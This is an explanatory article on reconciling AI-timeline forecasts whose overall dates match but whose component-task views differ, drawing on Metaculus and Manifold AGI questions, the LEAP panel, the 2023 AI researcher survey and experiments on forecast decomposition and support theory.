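# Updating a shared AI forecast when forecasters agree on the date but disagree on the tasks

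## What does it mean to agree on a date but disagree on the tasks?

Forecasters often predict the year in which artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some capability, such as writing all of a company's software without human help. A capability usually depends on several component tasks. Each forecaster's date for the capability is their overall forecast, and a group that wants to publish or act on one date combines these into a shared forecast. Two members of the group can have the same overall forecast and still disagree about which component tasks AI will manage early and which will delay the capability. Should the group change its shared forecast when it discovers such a disagreement?

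Ada and Ben are two invented forecasters predicting when AI will have a capability that requires two tasks, X and Y. Ada expects AI to achieve X in 2028 and Y in 2035, while Ben expects Y in 2028 and X in 2035. Because the capability requires both tasks, both forecasters date it to 2035. They disagree about the bottleneck task, the component task that sets the date because it is expected last. Ada's bottleneck task is Y, and Ben's is X.

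The same case also works in probabilities. Here are the chances Ada and Ben give for the end of 2030:

| | Task X | Task Y | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Ben | 20% | 90% | 18% |

Each forecaster treats the tasks as independent, meaning that success at one would not change the odds of the other, so each multiplies 0.9 by 0.2 to get 0.18. Nobody could recover the two probabilities from the 18% alone, because a forecaster who gave each task about 42% would report the same figure.

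Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the tasks are independent. With 90% on one task and 20% on the other, the chance of both can be anywhere from 10% to 20%. It is 20% if the harder task never arrives without the easier one, and 10% if the harder task always arrives when the easier one doesn't. If Ada thought that more computing power would bring both tasks along together, her estimate should be closer to 20%.

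### A forecast is more than its middle date

A date such as "2035" is shorthand for a full forecast, which spreads probability over all the possible dates. The forecast can be drawn as a rising curve that shows the probability that the capability will have arrived by each date. The median is the date at which the curve crosses 50%. The quartiles are the dates at which it crosses 25% and 75%, and the distance between them is a common measure of spread. The curve may never reach 100%, since a forecaster may give some probability to the capability never arriving.

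The median also differs from the average date, which a few very late possibilities can pull later. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a question on a prediction market site, once showed the headline "2031 expected", and a puzzled user pointed out that 2025 to 2029 had 62% of the probability. Both figures were right, because the headline was an average and the median was 2029 or earlier.

Forecasts with the same median can have quite different distributions. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is a question on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public. In an early 2025 snapshot, the median was April 2030, with quartiles at October 2026 and April 2038. By around mid-2026 the median was November 2030, only seven months later, but the quartiles had moved to March 2028 and October 2036. The middle half of the distribution had shrunk from eleven and a half years to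 about eight and a half. Some of that narrowing is just time passing without the event. Still, anyone planning for the next two years would have read the two forecasts very differently, and comparing only the medians would miss that difference.

Ada and Ben can agree on more than the median. Suppose Ben's curve for X is the same as Ada's curve for Y, and his curve for Y is the same as hers for X. Their overall curves are then identical, so comparing quartiles would not reveal the disagreement, and someone would have to ask them about the tasks to find it.

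### Three ways that tasks make up a capability

So far the capability has needed both tasks. That is one of three basic structures.

- The capability needs every task. The latest date counts. For independent tasks, the chance of having the capability by a given year is the product of the chances for the tasks. Ada and Ben both get 2035, and 18% by the end of 2030.
- Any one task is enough, as when X and Y are rival routes to the same result. The earliest date counts. The capability fails to arrive only if every route fails, so Ada and Ben both get 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 92% by the end of 2030, and both say 2028.
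- The tasks come in sequence, so that work on Y cannot start until X is finished. The durations add. Counting from 2026, read Ada's dates as two years of work on X and nine on Y. She gets 2037. Ben has nine years and then two, and also gets 2037.

Ada and Ben agree on the date in all three structures because their views mirror each other, but the structures differ in how much each task affects the date. Suppose X takes one year longer than each of them expected. If the capability needs both tasks, Ada's date stays at 2035 and Ben's moves to 2036. If either task is enough, Ada's date moves to 2029 and Ben's stays at 2028, because he expected Y to be finished first. If the tasks must be done in sequence, both dates move one year later.

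"The latest date counts" is only a rough rule when the dates are medians of full distributions. If a capability requires two independent tasks, each with a median of 2035, the chance of having both by then is 25%, so the capability's median is later than 2035, possibly by years. If either task is enough, the chance by 2035 is 75% and the median is earlier. The correction is small for Ada because she is nearly sure of X by 2035. It is larger when several tasks have similar medians. For tasks done in sequence, average durations add exactly, but medians add only approximately.

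Most real capabilities mix the structures. A capability might need two tasks, one with three possible routes and the other with several stages that must happen in order. Two people who agree on every task can then still reach different dates because they combine the tasks differently.

### What exactly the disagreement is about

With only two tasks, forecasters who disagree about which comes first also disagree about which comes last. With three, they can disagree about the order but agree on the last task, which is the bottleneck. For example, if the capability also needs Z, Ada might expect X in 2028, Z in 2031 and Y in 2035, while a colleague expects Z in 2028, X in 2031 and Y in 2035. Both will watch progress on Y. Ada and Ben disagree about the bottleneck, so news that would change Ada's date may not change Ben's.

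Forecasters can also agree on the order of tasks but disagree about how hard one of them is. Ada expects X in 2028, while someone else might expect it in 2034, a year before Y. This disagreement doesn't affect the 2035 date as long as X still comes before Y. But a six-year difference on one task probably comes from different views of how AI progress works, which may matter for Y too.

Forecasters can also disagree about which tasks the capability requires. One might think that X alone is enough and expect it in 2035. This forecaster would share Ben's date and his bottleneck task. The difference would show only if Y stalled, because Ben alone would then push back his date for the capability.

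### Dating different things under one name

These are all disagreements about the world, but forecasters can also seem to disagree because they use one name for two things. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The investor Nathan Benaich predicts "AGI 2027" in his annual State of AI Report without defining the term. An expert panel called LEAP gives a median date of 2050 for a system that beats top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Benaich may expect much faster progress than the panel, or he may mean something easier. Without his definition, we can't tell how much of the 23-year gap is a real disagreement.

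Sometimes forecasts within a single source differ with the wording of the question. Metaculus showed November 2030 for the first general AI system, while a question on the same list about the first "weakly general" system had a median of September 2027. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss a larger gap, from a survey of AI researchers, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires the economy to put the machines to use. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain some of the disagreement about AGI but leave a good deal unexplained, since people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, still reach very different dates.

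Forecasters can resolve this by replacing the name with the definition each has in mind. If Ada and Ben would each accept the other's date for the other's definition, they disagreed only about what the word means. Matching dates need the same check, though people are less likely to do it. If Ada uses "AGI" for office work and Ben also includes robots, the fact that both say 2035 is a coincidence, because they are forecasting different things.

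A disagreement about which tasks a milestone requires can easily be confused with a disagreement about what the milestone is. Telling them apart depends on how the milestone is defined. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts the date of a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. This definition names an outcome and lists no tasks. Two people can accept it and still disagree about whether AI must first learn to handle vague projects that last for months, which is a disagreement about facts. If the definition is itself a list of tests, someone who wants to add or remove a test is proposing a different capability.

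### A real case: the Metaculus question

The Metaculus question on general AI uses the second kind of definition, which requires one system that can do four things. The first three below follow the question's text as copied in March 2026 by Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. The fourth, on coding, follows Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that mirrors the Metaculus question.

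- Conversation: reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which human judges chat with a person and a machine and try to work out which is which. The test includes images and audio, and the judges have instructions to ask hard questions. One well-designed demonstration is enough.
- Robotics: put together a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. Again one demonstration is enough.
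- Knowledge: average at least 90% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions across many subjects.
- Coding: solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, counting only the first answer to each.

Manifold also requires a single system, integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while building the car. A bundle of separate specialist programs does not count. Manifold's text also requires a score of at least 75% in every MMLU subject, a condition missing from the March 2026 text of the Metaculus question. Small edits like this one change which tasks are required, so people forecasting from different versions are, strictly speaking, forecasting different things.

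As of late 2026, AI has met the knowledge requirement. In December 2023, Google reported that its Gemini Ultra model averaged 90.0% on MMLU.

Coding is almost certainly within reach too, though nobody seems to have published an APPS score for a recent leading model. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a survey of the field, gives a best interview-level score of 55.0%, from a 2023 method built on GPT-4. That figure looks badly out of date given results on harder problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, OpenAI's system also solved all twelve problems at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the main university programming contest. It needed nine submissions for the hardest one, which APPS scoring would not allow, but that problem was far above interview level. Metaculus can also resolve the question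 without a published score, by accepting a credible statement from a developer or the majority vote of a small committee.

The conversation requirement looks close to being met but is still open. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which students and paid online participants questioned a person and a machine at the same time by text. They picked GPT-4.5, prompted to act human, as the real person 73% of the time. But as a Manifold user pointed out, those conversations lasted five minutes. Two hours with images and audio gives a judge far more ways to identify the machine, including asking for things that commercial models refuse to do. No AI appears to have passed a test of that length.

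Robotics looks further off, although the evidence is mixed. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* describes robot arms that seated graphics cards in motherboard slots and cut zip ties. They succeeded 99% of the time, but with up to eight attempts at each step and after hours of practice on the particular task. Building a model car kit requires many different steps from written instructions, and a result in The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* is less encouraging for that kind of work. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 robot model could not load a sweet potato into an air fryer until a person talked it through each step. There seems to be no public demonstration of a robot assembling the car.

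So the date now depends on two tasks, the conversation test and the robot, and on the rule that a single system must do everything. A task that AI has already achieved has a probability of 100%, and multiplying by 100% doesn't change the result. Better exam scores or better coding can therefore no longer bring the date forward directly, and matter only as hints about the two remaining tasks.

Forecasts from 2025 suggest that the Metaculus crowd may regard the robot task as the bottleneck. *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), a separate Metaculus question, then had a median of May 2029, while the general AI question had a median of July 2032 in a snapshot Metaculus published that year. This evidence is weak because the Turing tests in the two questions are similar but not identical, and 175 people answered one question while 1,741 answered the other.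 Also, if two tasks each had a median of May 2029, the median date for completing both would be later anyway.

The published median doesn't show how likely forecasters think each task is. This example ignores the single-system rule, treats the two open tasks as independent, and takes the mid-2026 median as a 50% chance of general AI by November 2030. One forecaster could reach 50% by giving the conversation test a 95% chance and the robot task 53%. Another could swap those figures, and a third could give each task 71%. If a robot built the Ferrari tomorrow and nothing else changed, they would put the chance of general AI by November 2030 at 95%, 53% and 71% respectively.

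## How often do AI forecasters disagree in this way?

The large surveys of AI forecasters don't measure how often forecasters agree on the date but disagree on the tasks. To count cases like Ada and Ben's, a researcher would need to ask the same people to date a capability and each of its component tasks, then compare the answers person by person. Surveys collect some of this data but mostly publish it as group medians and ranges for each question. They do show that forecasters disagree widely about particular tasks and obstacles, and that people who expect similar outcomes sometimes have quite different reasons.

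### Dates for AGI and for coding

The most useful recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which produced the 2050 date for AGI mentioned earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP and surveys its members about once a month. The members include experts (computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers) and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The institute also surveys members of the public.

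The eighth wave of questions ran in April and May 2026. These are the median answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026):

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Year of AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 |

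The last row is about the 80% time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Both dates may be too late, since Todd (2026) found that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

The two groups nearly agree on AGI, and the group with the slightly later date for AGI also has the later date for coding. That isn't Ada and Ben's pattern, but finding their pattern takes at least two tasks, and this comparison has only one. Both groups also expect AGI about 20 years after eight-hour software tasks, so both presumably expect something else to be the bottleneck, though maybe not the same thing.

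For the AGI question, panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which may be later than when it first exists. Besides the skill and cost requirements mentioned earlier, the system must be commercially available and must meet the standard in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecast date therefore depends on when AI meets the standard in the last of these occupations, on the price, and on how quickly the panel accepts the evidence. Two panelists could both answer 2050 even if one expects such a system in 2040 followed by ten years of argument and the other expects it in 2049 followed by almost immediate agreement.

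The years in the table also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Someone who gives these answers, and an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, has an overall chance of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so her median without the assumption is around 2057. A colleague who is certain that AGI will arrive before 2100 could also have a median of 2057 but hold quite different views about what might prevent it.

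Two groups can have similar medians even when their members disagree widely. A group of three with dates of 2030, 2050 and 2090 has the same median as a group with 2048, 2050 and 2052. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared LEAP's four kinds of expert on questions from the first three waves and found statistically significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, about 8%, which is close to what chance alone would produce. Individual experts differed much more. A quarter of them predicted that AI-discovered drugs would account for 50% or more of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter predicted 10% or less.

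Which group is more optimistic can also change from one question to the next. In the same waves, the median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. On AI-discovered drugs in 2040, superforecasters gave the higher forecast, 45% against the experts' 25%. Neither outcome is a component task of AGI, and drug sales depend heavily on regulators. Still, the reversal suggests that forecasters who expect faster progress on one question don't always expect it on others. If they did, two people with the same overall forecast would rarely disagree about the tasks.

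### What panelists think will hold AI back

Panelists in the eighth wave also answered a question about what would enable or block AGI by 2040. That is close to asking for their bottlenecks, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the wave gives only the topic. A question from August and September 2025 covers similar ground, and its results are more detailed. In that wave, 277 experts considered seven possible weaknesses of AI. For each weakness, they predicted what percentage of the expert panel would call it a serious limitation of the best AI systems at the end of 2030. These figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025):

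| Possible limitation | Median prediction | Middle half of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |
| Collaboration between AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Hallucination (stating false things as fact) | 35% | 20–60% |
| Generalizing to new situations | 50% | 25–60% |
| Embodiment (robotics) | 50% | 30–75% |
| Metacognition and continual learning | 55% | 30–70% |

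Metacognition here means knowing what one doesn't know. Metacognition and continual learning together cover an AI's ability to correct itself and guide its own learning.

These are predictions about opinion, so a prediction that 30% of the panel will call reasoning a serious limitation does not mean there is a 30% chance that it will be one. The Forecasting Research Institute made this kind of error about another question in both the report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, and revised both after readers pointed it out.

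Although the ranges overlap a lot, we can't tell from them whether experts rank the limitations in different orders. Suppose half the experts predict 75% for embodiment and the other half predict 30%, and that predictions for generalization split the same way. If the same people give both high figures, the panel consists of optimists and pessimists, who will probably disagree about the date of AGI too. If the people who give the high figure for embodiment give the low one for generalization, and the other half do the reverse, the panel consists of people like Ada and Ben, who may well agree on the date. The medians and ranges would be the same in both cases.

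The experts' written reasons suggest some of each. Many of those who expect few problems think that more computing power and data will improve reasoning, memory and embodiment alike. Many of those who expect serious problems think the limitations are linked and that fixing them requires entirely new designs. The first view makes a person optimistic about the whole list, and the second makes them pessimistic about it.

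Other reasons apply to only one limitation, so someone can consistently be pessimistic about robots and optimistic about memory. A roboticist on the panel argued that robots are severely short of training data, while more hopeful panelists pointed to Waymo's driverless cars. On memory, most people thought the problem was solvable and disagreed mainly about when and how completely it would be solved.

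LEAP's individual answers could show how common each pattern is. Murphy and colleagues require panelists to answer all or almost all of the questions, so researchers can compare each person's views across questions. In November 2025 they planned to look for "schools of thought", clusters of people with similar answers across many questions. Ada and Ben's kind of disagreement would appear as two clusters with the same date for AGI but different predictions about the obstacles.

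### Similar forecasts, different reasons

Panelists' explanations give more direct evidence that people can expect the same outcome for different reasons. In the fourth wave, from November and December 2025, the median expert expected leading AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes "deep disagreements about the reasons" among forecasters who agreed on the direction of AI's effects. Some saw high valuations and the rush to build data centers as signs of a bubble. Others expected AI agents to let companies increase revenue without hiring more people. A large rise in revenue from agents would support the second explanation and weaken the first.

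Panelists who expect slow progress also disagree about the cause. Murphy and colleagues quote one who expected energy to be the main limit on AI, while another common view was that faster progress would require a massive change in the underlying technology. Although these obstacles aren't component tasks, they affect a forecast in a similar way. An energy shortage and a missing idea could each delay AGI until 2050, but cheap new power plants would greatly change the forecast of someone worried about energy and hardly change that of someone waiting for the idea.

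These are summaries and selected quotations, so they establish that the pattern exists without showing how common it is.

### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

Murphy and colleagues also measured disagreement. For each question, they combined everyone's full forecast into a single mixture, then split the variance of the mixture, a measure of its spread, into two parts:

variance of the mixture = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

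The variation in a group's forecasts is the sum of individual uncertainty, measured by the average of the individual variances, and disagreement, measured by the variance of the individual means. Across all the questions in the first three waves that let forecasters express uncertainty, 49% of the variation among experts came from individual uncertainty and 51% from disagreement. Disagreement made up a larger share among members of the public, at 63%.

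Murphy and colleagues made the split for each question separately. A split like this can miss Ada and Ben's disagreement completely if the question is about the date, but it finds the disagreement if the question is about one of the tasks. Task X counts as 1 if AI achieves it by the end of 2030 and 0 if it doesn't. Ada gives X a 90% chance and Ben gives it 20%, so the mixture gives 55%, with a variance of 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Ada's variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and Ben's is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which average 0.125. The remaining 0.1225, almost half of the total, is disagreement. Task Y gives the same result.

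For the capability, both forecasters say 18%. The disagreement is zero, and all of the variance is uncertainty.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

An older and much larger survey did include a long list of tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, journal version 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The forecast dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the design shows what a survey needs in order to detect disagreements about tasks.

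The list had 39 tasks, such as folding laundry, building a payment-processing website and writing a good high school history essay. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, if the lab chose to. Each respondent estimated dates for only four tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. For each task, the respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

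To average the curves, they took the mean of everyone's probabilities at each date. This is a reasonable way to summarize a group, but it can hide disagreements about order. For example, Ada and Ben's probabilities for the end of 2030 average 55% for both X and Y. If Ada's curve for X matches Ben's for Y, and her curve for Y matches his for X, the averaged curves for the two tasks are identical. A chart of the averages would then show X and Y arriving together, although both forecasters expect them seven years apart.

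The individual answers would help, but four tasks per person are too few to recover anyone's order for all 39 or to identify each person's bottleneck, the task they expected last. The list contains 741 possible pairs of tasks, and each respondent dated both tasks in only six. If respondents received their tasks at random, there was only about a 10% chance that a person's four included their bottleneck. Fewer than 5% of pairs of respondents would have had two or more tasks in common, the minimum needed for their answers to disagree about order. About 20 people would have dated both tasks in any given pair, enough for a rough check of how often people disagree about which task comes first.

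The listed tasks may not have included many respondents' bottlenecks. Respondents as a group gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, yet their median forecast for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 24 years away. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, that median moved 13 years earlier, from 2060, while forecasts for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average.

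### Why all tasks and all occupations got different dates

The survey's best-known puzzle is the 69-year gap between its dates for all tasks (2047) and all occupations (2116). The 2047 date comes from 1,714 respondents, who forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2116 date comes from 774 respondents, who forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, or only a little later. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

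Slow adoption by businesses doesn't explain this, because respondents to both questions were told to think about feasibility, not adoption.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. If both questions describe the same event, the wording alone moved the date by decades. Respondents may also see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the argument above assumes. The questions also differed in that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. And before dating the automation of all occupations, respondents dated it for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they named as likely to be among the last to become automatable.

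Part of the gap may come from naming one of the last occupations to be automated, which amounts to choosing a bottleneck. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for automating everything. This is a guess, since the survey did not separately test the effect of naming an occupation. If it is right, two matching overall forecasts are weaker evidence of agreement when only one forecaster has thought about the bottleneck.

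Even the answer format made a large difference. Some respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, while others gave years for fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines outperforming humans at every task, the median forecast was 34 years away when the years were fixed and 17 when the probabilities were fixed. Two researchers asked in different ways could therefore give very different dates despite sharing the same beliefs, or the same date despite disagreeing.

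### Disagreement about capabilities and about their effects

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, separates disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about the economic effects of a given rate of progress. Surveys often mix the two. Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios describing slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They also forecast economic growth, employment and other outcomes, both overall and assuming each scenario had happened.

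Forecasters can agree on growth for different reasons, much as Ada and Ben agree on a date. Carla and Dev are two invented economists who treat progress as either rapid or not. Carla gives rapid progress a 60% chance and expects annual growth of 3% if it happens. Dev gives it a 20% chance and expects 5%. Both expect 2% growth otherwise. Carla's overall forecast is 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 2% = 2.6%, and Dev's is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.6%.

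Karger and colleagues found that economists' overall forecasts were fairly close together, while the range of plausible outcomes was much wider under rapid progress. Views that cancel out, like Carla's and Dev's, could produce this result, but it could also happen because rapid progress is only one of the possibilities. If everyone gives it a 15% chance, a difference of two percentage points in growth under that scenario changes the overall forecast by only 0.3 points. Karger and colleagues also found that most of the experts' disagreement about long-run economic outcomes came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it from different beliefs about the pace of AI progress.

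This design can't reveal disagreements about individual tasks, because each scenario covers research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics together. Karger and colleagues told respondents to choose the scenario that matched best on balance, even if they expected slow progress in some areas and rapid progress in others. Someone who expects rapid progress in research but slow progress in robotics could therefore choose the moderate scenario, and so could someone who expects the reverse.

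## Does breaking a capability into tasks improve a forecast?

Learning that Ada and Ben disagree about the tasks is a reason to change the shared forecast only if their task forecasts contain information that their overall forecasts lack. Researchers have tested a closely related question, whether decomposition improves forecasts. In decomposition, a forecaster predicts each component task and computes the overall forecast from those predictions. Experiments suggest that this helps when the parts are much easier to judge than the whole, and that it can make forecasts much worse when they aren't.

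### How decomposition works

Ada can build her forecast for the end of 2030 in four steps.

1. Choose the tasks. Ada lists X and Y. The list should include everything the capability requires and nothing it can do without.
2. State how the tasks combine. Ada thinks the capability needs both. If either were enough, she would need a different formula.
3. Forecast each task on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded. Ada gives X a 90% chance. She then imagines a 2030 in which AI has achieved X, and gives Y a 22% chance in that world, slightly above her 20% for Y in general.
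4. Recombine. Ada multiplies 0.9 by 0.22 and gets about 20%, against 18% if she treats the tasks as independent.

The third step changes little here because Ada is nearly sure of X. Suppose instead that she gave each task a 50% chance. If she treated them as independent, she would get a 25% chance of success at both. If she thought success at X would raise the chance of Y to 80%, she would get 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%.

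Ada can use a simulation to forecast a date and not just a probability for one year. A computer draws a date for X and a date for Y from her two curves, keeps the later one, and repeats this thousands of times. The dates it keeps form her curve for the capability. If she thinks the tasks are linked, the draws must be linked too, so that an early date for X usually comes with an early date for Y.

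### When errors cancel and when they compound

When a forecast is computed from several estimates, their errors can partly cancel or compound. If Ada multiplies an estimate that is 20% too high by one that is 20% too low, the result is only 4% too low (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives the example of two estimates that are both 20% too high, which make the result 44% too high.

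Splitting a forecast into more parts widens the gap between the effects of independent and shared errors. Suppose a forecaster splits a quantity into four parts and is typically wrong about each by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, some offset others and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.25. If all four errors are in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of about 5. A direct guess that is usually within a factor of three would be less accurate than the product with independent errors, but more accurate than the one with errors in the same direction. Errors in AI forecasts are likely to be shared, because a single belief, such as how fast computing power will grow, can affect a forecaster's estimate for every task.

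When a capability needs every task, it arrives when the last task does, so errors in the task estimates matter only if they change the latest date. Taking the latest of many estimates also tends to make the forecast too late. Suppose ten tasks will all arrive in 2035, and a forecaster's estimates scatter randomly around that year. Her latest estimate will almost certainly fall after 2035, so her date for the capability will be too late even though her task estimates are right on average.

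### Experiments on estimating quantities

MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through advertisements in a University of Oregon newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate quantities either directly or by combining estimates of their parts. The table shows six of the ten quantities. The last two columns give the factor by which the typical answer was off, where 1.0 is perfect.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | Correct answer | Direct | From parts |
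|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat production, bushels per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Decomposition reduced the error for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, though only three of those improvements were statistically significant. It increased the error for three of the four smaller quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed two studies from 1975 and 1988. For six large, very uncertain quantities from the 1988 study, the typical error fell from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. For five smaller, more familiar ones, it rose from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 2.3.

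Splitting the question about Argentine immigrants added errors without making anything easier. People had to supply the US population as one of the parts, and the typical answer was off by nearly a factor of two. Their estimates of each part also varied as much as direct estimates of the whole.

People who worked from parts were also less sure of their answers. They expected 33% of their estimates to be within 10% of the truth, but 9% were. People who estimated directly expected 39% to be that close, but 11% were. Both groups were badly overconfident, though those who worked from parts were slightly less so.

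Donald MacGregor's later review of this research, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends the method mainly for highly uncertain estimates, such as numbers in the millions or quantities in unfamiliar units. It warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

AI forecasts fit this advice only partly. Breaking up a question helped most in these experiments when it spared people from estimating numbers too large for them to have a feel for, and the date of AGI, though very uncertain, isn't such a number. The condition that the parts be easier to judge than the whole applies better to AI forecasts. "When will AI score 90% on this exam?" is probably easier to judge than the date of AGI, because forecasters can look at a trend in scores, but "When will AI have good judgment?" probably isn't.

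### Forecasting what an opponent will do

*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent experiment that used real forecasts with probabilities. The researchers asked 96 people in Spain about three decisions in April 2019: whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days, whether the head of Coca-Cola would announce a marijuana-based drink, and whether Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court tournament.

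For each decision, participants first gave a direct forecast. They then estimated the lowest chance of success at which the person would act and the chance that the action would succeed. Finally, they gave a second direct forecast.

Gomez and colleagues combined the two middle answers in four ways. For example, a participant might think that May would call an election if she had at least a 40% chance of winning, and that her actual chance of winning is 60%.

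- If May simply follows the rule, she is certain to act, because 60% is more than 40%. The forecast is 100%.
- Dividing the chance of success by the sum of the two numbers gives 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 60%.
- A logit formula, which economists use to model choices that are partly random, gives e^0.6 ÷ (e^0.6 + e^0.4), or about 55%.
- The fourth method allows for the participant's uncertainty about both numbers. The forecast moves closer to 50% the less the participant claims to know about the subject.

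Gomez and colleagues compared accuracy using the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The first method did worse than direct forecasting because its forecasts were nearly always 0% or 100%, so its mistakes usually received the worst possible score. The other three methods did better than direct forecasting, although they made the best forecasters less accurate while helping the weakest.

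Caution alone may explain much of that improvement. The logit formula always produces a forecast between 27% and 73%, and forecasts in that range never score very badly. Gomez and colleagues don't report whether moving the direct forecasts toward 50% by a similar amount would improve them as much, which would be a good check. About half of the recomposed forecasts still scored worse than 0.25. There were only three events, so a different outcome in one could have changed the ranking of the methods.

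The second direct forecasts are more encouraging. Participants changed their first answer in roughly 30% of cases, and in those cases the Brier score improved by an average of 0.05. Thinking about the parts seems to have helped even when participants didn't calculate a forecast from them.

### Listing possibilities raises their probability

Decomposition can also change people's beliefs just by naming the parts. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave 59 Stanford physicians a description of a woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and for "none of the above", which received 50% on average. The other half saw a list that named three more diagnoses before "none of the above". They gave those three and the remainder a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none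 of the above".

In a second experiment, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a heart attack patient. Each judged the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in the hospital, dying later but within a year, living one to ten years, or living longer. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

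Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argue that people judge descriptions of events, and that a possibility gets more weight when the description mentions it. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the formula:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Here s is support, the strength of the evidence a person has in mind for each description. Suppose four possibilities each have a support of 1, and people give unnamed alternatives only half their proper weight. Someone judging the first possibility compares its support of 1 with 1.5 for the other three, half their actual 3, and answers 1 ÷ 2.5 = 40%. Doing the same for all four gives a total of 160%. Koehler and colleagues asked 115 people for the probability that a student was majoring in each of the only four possible subjects, and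 only seven gave totals of 100% or less.

The effect largely disappears when there are only two possibilities. Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of medical students for the probability that the heart attack patient would survive the hospital stay, and another for the probability that he would die. The two groups' average estimates added up to 99%.

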